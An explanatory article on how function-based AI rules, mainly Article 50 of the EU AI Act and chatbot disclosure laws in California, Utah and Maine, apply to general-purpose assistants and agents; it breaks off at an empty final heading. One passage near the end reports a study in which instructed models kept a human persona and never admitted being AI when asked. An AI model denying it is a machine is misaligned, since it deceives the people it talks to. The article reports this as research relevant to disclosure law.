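# Regulating AI by function: how rules for chatbots, deepfakes and platforms apply to models that do everything

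## How AI law came to sort systems by function

AI law governs how companies, public bodies and individuals may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The most extensive example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies alongside other laws that cover AI products, including the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. Several US states have passed their own laws on chatbots and AI-generated content.

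Many of these laws contain function-based rules, which are legal duties that each apply to one thing an AI system does, such as conversing or generating images. The fact that makes a rule apply is its trigger.

Under the AI Act, for example, a company that offers a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. This duty applies when a system interacts directly with people. Someone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the Digital Services Act, a social network must give people a way to report illegal posts, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows of illegal material and leaves it up. These rules apply because the network stores posts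 at its users' request, whether or not AI is involved.

Chatbot rules apply to the company behind the chatbot, deepfake rules to the person who made the video, and platform rules to the business that stores the post. This division caused little trouble for a long time because customer-service bots, face-swapping programs and video-sharing sites were different products. A single AI assistant on sale in December 2026 may hold the conversation, make the video and publish it.

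### When each function had its own program

Rules written for one kind of AI product used to fit because each model usually did one job. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how developers of traditional machine learning trained a model on examples that people had labelled for one task. A second task needed a second labelled dataset and a second model. Models could also depend heavily on their original data. For example, a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. In the early 2010s, deep learning let developers adjust an existing network to a new task instead of starting from scratch, though the adjusted network still usually did one job.

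So each function came in a separate product. A classifier took an input and returned a label or a score. An image generator returned pictures, often of a single kind, and a chatbot returned text, often from a script. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, only computed scores from five or six variables, including the defendant's age and employment status. Because each product did only what it was made for, legislators could sort products by either their purpose or what they did.

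### One model, many functions

Foundation models, which became prominent around 2020, do not fit this arrangement. Developers train them on very large and varied datasets, and the same model then serves many applications. Gstrein and colleagues also point to "emergence", meaning that the model's abilities arise from patterns in the training data and not from explicit design. The developer therefore never wrote a complete list of functions for lawyers to classify.

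To process text, software cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model calculates from these lists which token is likely to come next. The software adds that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. To handle pictures, developers add an encoder that cuts each one into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers of the same form. Sound goes in as short slices of the recording, also converted to this form. The model can then process words, patches and slices in one sequence.

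Some models that produce pictures have a vocabulary of picture codes as well as one of words. They predict the codes one after another, just as they predict words, and a decoder turns the finished series into pixels. Chameleon, which researchers at Meta described in 2024, works this way. It uses a single network for codes and words, and represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. Other models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains.

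A general-purpose model can do classification without a separate classifier or other added components. A user can upload a photograph, ask whether the person in it looks angry, and receive the label as a sentence.

From the outside, it is hard to tell a single fused model from several models behind one interface. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has been both. In autumn 2023 its language model wrote a description of the picture the user wanted and passed it to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator. In 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into the model GPT-4o itself. Users typed the same sort of request into the same box before and after. With two models, a developer can inspect the description that passes between them, or switch off the image generator and leave the rest running. With a fused model, the developer can do neither and must rely on training and on checks on inputs and outputs. Both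 arrangements are integrated systems, meaning single AI products that understand input, generate content and take actions, through one model or several.

A model acts through tools, which are operations that other software can perform, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a payment. A developer gives the model a written description of each tool. When a tool would help with the user's request, the model produces a short structured text that names the tool and supplies details such as the email's recipient and message. The surrounding software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as new input. The cycle repeats until the task is done. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions in this way.

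The AI Act's distinction between a model and a system matters because a model only produces output, while the software around it acts on that output, for example by sending an email. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that is built on such a model and can serve many purposes. The chatbot, deepfake and marking rules concern systems and their output, while a separate set of duties falls on the companies that supply general-purpose models. If five companies each build an assistant on the same fused model, there are five systems and one model. If one company joins a language model, a speech model and an image model behind a single interface, there is one system with up to three model suppliers, and fusing the models would not remove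 any of the duties that apply to the system.

### From uses to general-purpose models

The AI Act acquired this two-level structure after its first draft. In a White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed judging the risk of an AI application by its sector and intended use, and the draft Act of April 2021 kept that approach. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that a system that screened job applicants could face strict obligations under the draft, while a spam filter would not. The Commission deliberately left the underlying models unregulated.

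When the draft AI Act appeared in April 2021, GPT-3, a language model with no single use, had been out for ten months. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, reports that the Institute and others warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that general-purpose AI cut across the draft's high-risk categories. The Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. In May 2022 the Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reported a warning from another organisation, ALLAI, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act risked stifling innovation.

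Accounts differ on how much lawmakers understood before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Boine and Rolnick (2023) write in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that policymakers recognised the gap after the chatbot became widely available, when the text was already far advanced. Uuk calls this kind of account incomplete. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member state governments, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, and France pressed the question through 2022. Uuk has an obvious interest in the claim that the Institute saw the problem first, but the dates on its papers support it. ChatGPT made the issue more urgent. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and in June the European Parliament proposed a tiered set of duties for foundation models. Parliament and Council negotiators settled the final compromise that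 December.

The result was a second layer of law, with duties that do not depend on how a model is used. Suppliers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the developers who build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suppliers of free and open-source models generally have only the last two duties. Suppliers of the most capable models, open or closed, must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

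Boine and Rolnick doubted that such an addition could work. Adding general-purpose AI to a text built around end uses was, they wrote, "like trying to fit a square peg into a round hole." In their 2023 paper, a conference draft written during the negotiations, they criticized the notion of "intended purpose", the use for which the provider says a system is meant. The Act took the notion from product safety law, where it makes sense. A permeable fabric must meet one European standard if the manufacturer sells it for reinforcing roads and another if it is sold for dams. From the purpose, the manufacturer knows which tests to run and the buyer knows what the product should be able to do. In the draft AI Act, the intended purpose also influenced whether a system counted as high-risk, how far testing had to go, what level of accuracy was appropriate and how long the provider had to keep records.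 GPT-3 had no intended purpose, so none of these requirements had a reference point for a system of that kind.

The final Act answers part of this objection, because its duties for model suppliers don't depend on an intended purpose. Its high-risk rules still do, so the objection mostly holds there. It is weaker against the transparency rules, because an observer can check whether a system converses with someone or generates a picture, whatever the provider says the product is for. A general assistant easily meets those triggers, and the more common problem in practice is that it meets several at once.

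Lawmakers have since come to rely a little less on a system's intended purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers providers of systems intended to make such material. Whatever purpose they declare, it also covers providers of general systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.

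The older way of sorting persists in the same regulation. One of its annexes lists the codes that define which kinds of AI an official assessment body is competent to check. Conventional machine learning has separate codes for structured data, for signals and audio, for text, and for images and video. All generative AI, including every system built on a general-purpose model, shares one code. "Agentic AI" falls under another, reserved for emerging technologies that no other code covers, although most current agents are built on general-purpose models and so would seem to belong under the generative code. The newest products fit this classification least well, but the overlap may do little harm because the codes impose no duties on the companies that make AI.

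### Article 50 and its dates

The AI Act's main function-based rules are the four transparency duties in Article 50. Two apply to the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The other two apply to the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

| Paragraph | Trigger | Duty | Who bears it |
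|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | The system interacts directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI | Provider |
| 50(2) | The system generates or alters images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form, so that software can detect its origin | Provider |
| 50(3) | The system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Inform the people exposed to it | Deployer |
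| 50(4) | The system makes or alters a deepfake, or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Deployer |

Each duty has exceptions, such as when it is obvious that the other party is a machine, or when a human editor has reviewed a text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, but it did not extend the deadline for the other three duties. An established chat assistant that also drew pictures therefore had to disclose from August that it was a machine, while its pictures could go unmarked until December. A rival that entered the market in September had to meet both duties from its first day. The extension has now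 expired, and providers who fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Most companies will turn first to the Commission's guidelines for the meaning of the four triggers, but the guidelines' legal status took some months to settle. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only the wording. The guidelines would apply only once formally adopted, which had to wait for the translations. So for at least the first weeks that the Article 50 duties were binding, the official guidance on them did not yet apply. The Commission reportedly adopted the guidelines on 5 November and published them in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. The official text is available in 23 languages from the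 European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The page gives no date for formal adoption, but the Commission last updated it on 5 November, which is consistent with the reported date.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show how the Commission expects authorities to treat a product with several functions. If a system generates images while interacting directly with a person, its provider may have to comply with both the first and second paragraphs of Article 50 of the AI Act. If the system can also produce deepfakes, or text published on matters of public interest, the deployer may have to comply with the fourth paragraph as well. On this reading, the duties attached to each function apply together, and no function is treated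 as the main one. The guidelines are non-binding even once adopted, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

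## Listing what a system does and who answers for it

The duties attached to each function apply together, so a provider that overlooks a function will probably miss a duty. Classifying an AI product therefore starts with listing what it does, such as answering a caller, guessing a customer's age, changing a photo or paying a bill. Each entry should also record the data used, the outside services involved and the people affected. The provider should complete this list before asking which rules apply and who has to comply with them.

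### Why acts come first

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this approach in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide for companies that offer AI agents in the EU. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the domain it works in, the actions it takes in the outside world, and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents share the same design, a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties under the Act, even though both can run on identical technology.

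The paper sorts agents into nine categories, three of which appear below. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices.

| Kind of agent | What it does | What it connects to | Laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, looks up orders, makes refunds | Customer records, payment services, email or chat | Article 50; GDPR; Digital Services Act if it runs on a platform; high-risk rules if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
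| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Applicant records, calendars, email | High-risk rules; GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, schedules meetings, books travel | Email, calendars, travel services | Article 50; GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act for some home assistants |

For a general assistant, the columns are more useful than the rows, because the rows still classify each agent as if it had one job. An assistant that books a holiday, researches a city, writes code and publishes a post would fall into four of the nine categories, and none of the nine covers responding to the user's mood.

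Nannini and colleagues fill in the columns by asking four questions about each tool an agent can use. They ask whether it processes personal data, whether it connects to a smart device or a related service, whether it publishes or moderates content on a platform, and whether it operates in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance. Each yes points to a different law.

This method misses some acts that matter for function-based rules. It goes tool by tool, but a fused model can draw a picture, translate a page or react to an angry voice without calling any tool. The four questions are also meant to identify laws other than the AI Act, so none covers whether the system talks to people or generates content. The provider has to add the acts that the model performs without tools.

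In a summary also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*, co-author Smith condenses the advice to "Inventory first, classify second." The paper's own compliance sequence reverses this order, with classification at Step 2 and the tool-by-tool inventory at Step 9. Smith's order is safer because a company that has not yet listed what its agent does cannot know whether the agent ranks job applicants.

It helps to word the entries consistently. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) describe each use of AI by a capability, an inference and the data behind it, as in "Identify + faces + in CCTV footage". The capability is one of eight verbs: estimate, forecast, compare, detect, identify, discover, generate and act. They wrote these rules to analyse 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm. The verbs do not match legal categories; for example, machine translation and an invented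 picture both count as "generate". But the wording separates acts that ordinary language runs together, such as detecting a face (noticing that a picture contains one) and identifying it (saying whose it is).

### One request, ten acts

Suppose that a user asks an assistant, by voice, for help with a trip to a small town. The assistant does ten things.

| | Act | Data it uses | Outside service it touches | People it affects |
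|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hears the user's voice and responds to their mood | The user's speech | None | The user |
| 2 | Searches the web for things to do | The user's query | A search service | The user |
| 3 | Summarises articles about the town | The articles | Publishers' websites | The user and the articles' authors |
| 4 | Translates a page | The page's text | The page's website | The user |
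| 5 | Removes dust from a photo | The photo | None | The user and anyone in the photo |
| 6 | Generates a realistic image of the town's mayor | The request and the mayor's likeness | None | The mayor |
| 7 | Writes code to add up the cost of the trip | Prices and dates | None | The user |
| 8 | Emails a hotel clerk | The user's dates and the clerk's address | An email service | The clerk and the user |
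| 9 | Books a room through a web form | The user's name and payment details | The hotel's website | The user and the hotel |
| 10 | Posts the image of the mayor publicly | The image | A social network | The mayor and anyone who sees the post |

The first entry could be split further, because the assistant detects stress or excitement in a voice and then generates a reply to suit it. Listing only "voice conversation" would hide the fact that the assistant infers the user's mood.

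The last column matters because the mayor, the clerk and the people who see the post have not asked the assistant for anything. A company that thought only about its customers would leave them out.

### Models, systems, services, features and outputs

Rules also differ in what they apply to. The AI Act has separate duties for models and systems, the duty to label a deepfake applies to a particular output, and the Digital Services Act applies to services. Whether a rule applies can even depend on a single feature, as with the marking duty's exception for functions that only assist with standard editing.

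One app can contain a general-purpose model, an interactive system, a hosting service and a picture that needs a label. The company has to check each rule against the part of the app it covers, but does not have to put the whole app in one category. Article 50, for example, does not explicitly apply to models, but the European Commission encourages model suppliers to build marking into their models, which makes compliance easier for companies that build on those models.

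The Act's two-level structure needs a clear line between a model and a system, and existing definitions do not provide one. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to use them. A system would then be one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects the parts.

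On this test, a company's standing instructions to its assistant are part of the system, and so is a database the assistant searches. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a model, is part of the model. A safety filter could be part of either, depending on whether it has its own trained parameters.

A company that attaches an adapter therefore changes the model but will rarely take on the model supplier's duties. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a company takes on those duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and adapters normally need far less.

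Whether a rule applies to a model or to the system built on it can decide who answers for a harm and what the remedy covers. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court's conviction of the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, for producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that parts of their system had elicited the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The ban and the remedy both applied to the service, though the data may have remained in the model.

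Even the number of systems a company has can be disputed. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that hands work to three specialist agents, which retrieve information, write code and draft email. The four agents could count as one system if the specialists serve only as internal parts, or as four if the company also offers each specialist separately. The count affects how many assessments the company may have to carry out.

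In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that models and systems are good units for regulating agents, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it has in use. They point to recent laws in California and New York that instead reserve their heavier duties for large developers. This avoids disputes about where a system ends but, as they acknowledge, may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. It also suits function-based rules badly, because a hotel clerk has the same reason to want to know that an email came from a machine whatever the size of the company behind it.

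### Provider, deployer, both or neither

A company that sells an assistant under its own name is the assistant's provider, even if another company trained the underlying model. An organisation is a deployer if it has authority over the use of a system. The European Commission's guidelines take this to mean that the organisation accepts responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it uses it. A deployer does not need technical control.

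On this reading, a hotel that buys an assistant and puts it on its website unchanged is a deployer. If the hotel retrains the assistant on its own data and puts it into service under the hotel's name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The company that supplied the assistant remains responsible for the original system.

The deployer is the organisation, not the employee who types the prompt, even if the organisation hires freelancers to do the work. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it makes no decisions about the agency's use of AI. A company outside the EU can still have either role. For example, a foreign company that posts a deepfake on the open internet can be a deployer under the Act, but not if the content reaches Europe through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

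A company that builds an image generator and uses it to make deepfakes holds both roles, so it has the provider's duty to mark the output and the deployer's duty to label it.

Hosting services, broadcasters and others that only distribute content made by someone else are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks and labels, and they may have duties under the Digital Services Act or other laws. Adding a label to a video does not make a platform a deployer. A platform that runs the AI itself, as X does with its chatbot Grok, is in a different position. In their incident study, Allmendinger and colleagues likewise count a platform whose own AI answers in public as a deployer, but not a page that only publishes other people's output.

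Some writers use "deployer" differently from the AI Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses it for a company that adapts a trained model for a specific use. Under the Act, that company is often a provider, because it usually offers the result under its own name.

Deployers also seem harder to identify than providers. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently apply the same written definitions to a sample of incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for the provider but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer, probably because products carry their provider's name, while a report may contain little about who was using them. A company classifying its own product has more information than a news report contains, but it may still not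 know who its customers' customers are.

Some businesses that an agent relies on have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of third-party tools are neither model providers nor system providers. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on written agreements between the provider and its suppliers. Nannini and colleagues object that a provider cannot already have such an agreement when an agent finds a new tool while running.

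### Purely personal use

The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The Commission's guidelines treat an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade or freelance occupation. Their examples of personal use include a student's homework, deepfakes of household members, and deepfakes that an individual spreads on social media in a personal capacity. Sharing content publicly therefore does not by itself make someone a deployer.

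The boundary of personal use is less clear when someone sells a single AI-made picture. Allmendinger and colleagues treat selling the output as outside personal use, while the Commission's test depends on whether the economic benefit is regular.

The exclusion covers only the user. If someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, the provider must still ensure the image carries a machine-readable mark. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says more loosely in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the rules do not affect the private use of AI systems. That is true for users, but a provider must comply with them even if all its customers are private. Users are still subject to other laws, such as those on defamation.

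Because of the personal-use exclusion and the treatment of hosts, the AI Act does not require a visible label from either a private individual who makes and posts a deepfake or a social network that only hosts it. The provider must still mark the deepfake, but viewers may not be able to see the mark.

### How the list goes wrong

A company should list the acts its system performs, but it can easily list components instead. In the trip example, one browser tool might search the web, fill in the hotel's form and post the picture, yet it would appear only once on a list of components. Components can also change while the act stays the same, as happened when ChatGPT stopped relying on a separate image generator.

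Listing every sequence of acts is not practical either. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools can follow up to *k*ⁿ paths in *n* steps, so ten tools and five steps allow up to 100,000 paths. The kinds of act are few enough to list, but the same act can have very different consequences. For example, an email tool can be used to confirm a hotel room or to reject a job applicant. The list therefore needs to include the uses a provider can reasonably foresee, as well as those it intends.

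A product's marketing name is a poor substitute for a list of its functions, since something sold as a "travel assistant" may also write code and make pictures of politicians. Marketing is still evidence of a system's intended purpose. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, say that banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reads the draft as expecting a provider that designs a system for several uses to list them all. Gardhouse and colleagues write that, under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials.

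Finally, the list goes out of date. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that a company connects to its hiring records and uses to rank applicants. The software may have changed very little, but the new use may be high-risk. AAIF advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. An agent that can find new tools for itself may start doing things that aren't on the list without any decision by the company. Smith's summary recommends restricting such agents to a defined catalogue of tools. The company could then update the list whenever it adds a tool to the catalogue.

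## When a system must say that it is a machine

Almost every AI assistant talks to people, so the chatbot duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act is usually the first to check. It applies when a system interacts directly with people, a condition the European Commission's guidelines break into four elements. There must be an AI system, the provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or machines.

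### The four elements

The disclosure rule applies only to AI systems, which excludes simple automation such as out-of-office emails or scripted quick replies. Any product built on a language model counts as an AI system.

Interaction means a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what a person says or does, whether in text, speech or physical movement. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange. A door camera that recognises employees' faces does not interact with them, because it only collects data.

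The duty to disclose applies only when people interact with an AI system directly, not when its output reaches them only through another person. If a call-centre worker uses AI to help write replies, the customer is interacting with the worker. But a company is not exempt merely because its staff could step in. When a service mixes AI and human replies, the Commission expects the company to disclose the AI ones, unless staff properly review them and send them as the customer's main contact.

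The natural persons may be the system's users, at work or at home, or people the system contacts on a user's behalf. Traffic solely between machines, such as one agent's calls to another, is excluded if the output is not meant to reach a person.

The guidelines apply the duty to voice assistants, customer-service chatbots, social media bots, humanoid robots and coding agents. They exclude recommender systems, autocompletion of text and code, automated translation, and search that retrieves information without generating or changing anything. Some of these examples are hard to reconcile with the definition. Someone who enters a destination in a route planner sends one prompt and gets one reply, yet the Commission excludes single-turn route planners. This is probably because an interaction must have "a genuine conversational or responsive character", and a tool that turns one fixed kind of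 input into one fixed kind of output has little of that character.

### When one text box does all of these

A general assistant can recommend a restaurant, finish a sentence, translate a page, search the web and hold a conversation, all from one text box. The guidelines contain no specific rule for this case. The most natural reading is that Article 50(1) covers the whole assistant, because it applies to systems and this system is intended to converse. On that reading, overlapping functions cause little trouble. In the trip example, the user would get one notice at the start, and the provider would not have to work out whether translating the page needed its own.

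The duty is harder to apply to products that become conversational gradually. A shop's search box that returns a list of washing machines is outside the duty. If the shop adds a written answer above the list and invites follow-up questions, the box becomes conversational and the duty applies. (Whether such a box is also a search engine under the Digital Services Act is a separate question.) The Commission considers general notices insufficient, so a line at the foot of the page saying that the site's services use AI would not be enough. The shop would need a notice at the search box itself, no later than the customer's first exchange with the AI.

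### Notices and reminders

Providers can choose the form of the disclosure, as long as people can easily notice and understand it. A chatbot can open with a sentence saying that it is AI, a voice assistant can say so aloud, and an email from an agent can carry a label at the top. The Commission rejects some methods when providers use them on their own, including a clause in the terms of service, a watermark that only software can read, the word "assistant", a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs", and a distinctive tone at the start of a call.

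One prominent notice before the first interaction, repeated at the start of each new session, is usually enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where the risks are greater. The guidelines mention users who are children, elderly or disabled, conversations in which people may be distressed or become attached to the system, and advice on health, money or law. US companion chatbot laws have their own rules on notices.

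It is hard to decide when a general assistant should remind users that it is AI, because a conversation may start with a holiday and end with a question about chest pain. The provider can remind everyone at intervals, or have the system watch for sensitive subjects and remind people when one comes up. Frequent reminders may lead people to stop reading them, a risk the Commission calls "banner blindness". Whichever option the provider chooses, the system must disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about this.

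### Agents that contact other people

An agent often deals with people who never chose to use it, such as the hotel clerk in the trip example. The Commission expects the agent to disclose to them that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The email to the clerk would therefore need to name the guest and state that an AI system wrote it on the guest's behalf. A separate duty may also require the email to carry a machine-readable mark.

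When a provider cannot know in advance whom an agent will meet, the guidelines call for a design that makes the agent disclose that it is a machine wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company. In the hotel booking example, Article 50(1) does not apply if only the hotel's software reads the web form, because the exchange is then between machines, but it probably applies if a clerk reads the form's comments field. Since the agent cannot tell which kind of hotel it is dealing with, the safer design adds the disclosure to any field that a person might read.

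The law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), calls this "a decisively agentic reading" of the provision. The reading may be too broad in including a duty to name the person behind the agent. That duty appears only in the non-binding guidelines, not in Article 50(1) itself, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission had added to the law. Some users also have good reasons to make an enquiry without giving their name.

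Agents should also identify themselves as AI to the people who instruct them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising a payment. In *EU AI Act Update*, another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, reads the guidelines as also requiring an agent to restate at those steps whom it acts for.

Before the duty took effect, few agents seem to have worked this way. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agents identified themselves by default to the websites and services they dealt with, so some may have disclosed more than their documentation indicated. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer warns that website operators can no longer tell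 human visitors from legitimate agents or bots that copy content. Article 50(1) does little for those operators because it protects people and excludes traffic between machines.

### The exception for obvious cases

A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. To apply this test, the provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market. It then asks whether an average member of that audience would realise this in the circumstances.

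The Commission limits the exception to cases where "there is almost no doubt left". Its examples include code-review chatbots available only to professional developers, internal assistants for trained staff, diagnostic tools for trained health professionals, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. Helpdesk chatbots and robotic pets that closely resemble real animals do not qualify. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one when they meet it.

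A general assistant that anyone can download will rarely qualify for the exception, since its audience includes children and people who know little about AI. The same model can therefore need a notice in a consumer app but not in a tool sold only to programmers. A coding agent that also replies to strangers in a public software project would probably lose the exception for those replies, because the provider no longer controls who reads them.

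A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes witness statements must disclose that it is AI. Neither exception affects consumer law. If someone subscribes to an AI coaching service, the seller may have to disclose before the sale that AI provides the coaching, even if this is obvious.

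### Disclosure laws in California, Utah and Maine

Article 50(1) applies to a system because of what it is intended to do, whatever its provider's motives. California's 2018 bot law, by contrast, requires an intent to deceive. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

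California's bot law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). This definition fits a spam account on a social network better than an assistant that occasionally acts for a user. A proposed revision, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (California Legislature, 2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

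California has since added a customer service rule that does not depend on deceit. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) on 28 September, and its official digest still describes the 2018 prohibition as existing law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. If the customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Faisal (2026), *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*. Customer service includes service to prospective customers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill,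 so the rule could cover a sales chatbot.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. People in licensed or state-certified occupations must disclose it at the start, without being asked, if the AI collects sensitive data, such as health records, or gives personal advice that someone could rely on for a major decision. A business that discloses at the start and throughout is protected from enforcement under these rules. Others risk fines of up to $2,500 for each violation.

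The Utah rules come from the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). The act placed them in chapter 75 of the state's commerce code, and they are now in chapter 77. Amendments in 2026 appear to have changed only cross-references. The July 2027 repeal date in the 2025 act applies to a different chapter, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act.

A rule that requires disclosure only when someone asks depends on an honest answer. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers instructed three models to keep up a human persona, then asked each one questions such as "Are you an AI?", repeating every question 20 times. None of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so current ones may behave differently. A Utah business that gave such an instruction would break the law, but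 a customer who was misled might never find out.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits the use of a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer if it may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human. The use is lawful if the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The law applies even if the business does not intend to deceive anyone. Because it covers any computer technology, it can apply to a scripted program that falls outside the EU and Utah rules. A breach violates Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

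Suppose a large retailer sells washing machines through an AI agent in a web chat. The agent uses the name Emma and writes like a person. It tells the truth about the machines but does not mention that it is AI, and the customer does not ask.

| Law | Must Emma disclose that it is AI? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, by the first exchange | Very little, since the shop is open to the public |
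| California bot law (2018) | Probably not | Intent to pass Emma off as human in order to deceive customers about what it tells them |
| California AB 1609 (from January 2027) | Yes, if the retailer's revenue exceeds $500 million | A smaller retailer |
| Utah | No | A clear question from the customer |
| Maine | Probably yes | A name and manner that make the machine apparent |

The laws also differ in who must act. If the retailer bought Emma from a software company and uses it unchanged under that company's name, Article 50(1) binds the software company as provider. The state laws bind the retailer, as the business that uses the agent.

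In the United States, the hotel clerk has less protection than Emma's customer. Maine's law does not apply because the clerk is at work and is not a consumer. Utah's disclosure rule binds businesses that supply consumers, but here the consumer is using the agent. California's bot law could protect the clerk, but only if the traveller used the agent to deceive. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers both the clerk and Emma's customer.

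### Whether disclosure changes how people respond

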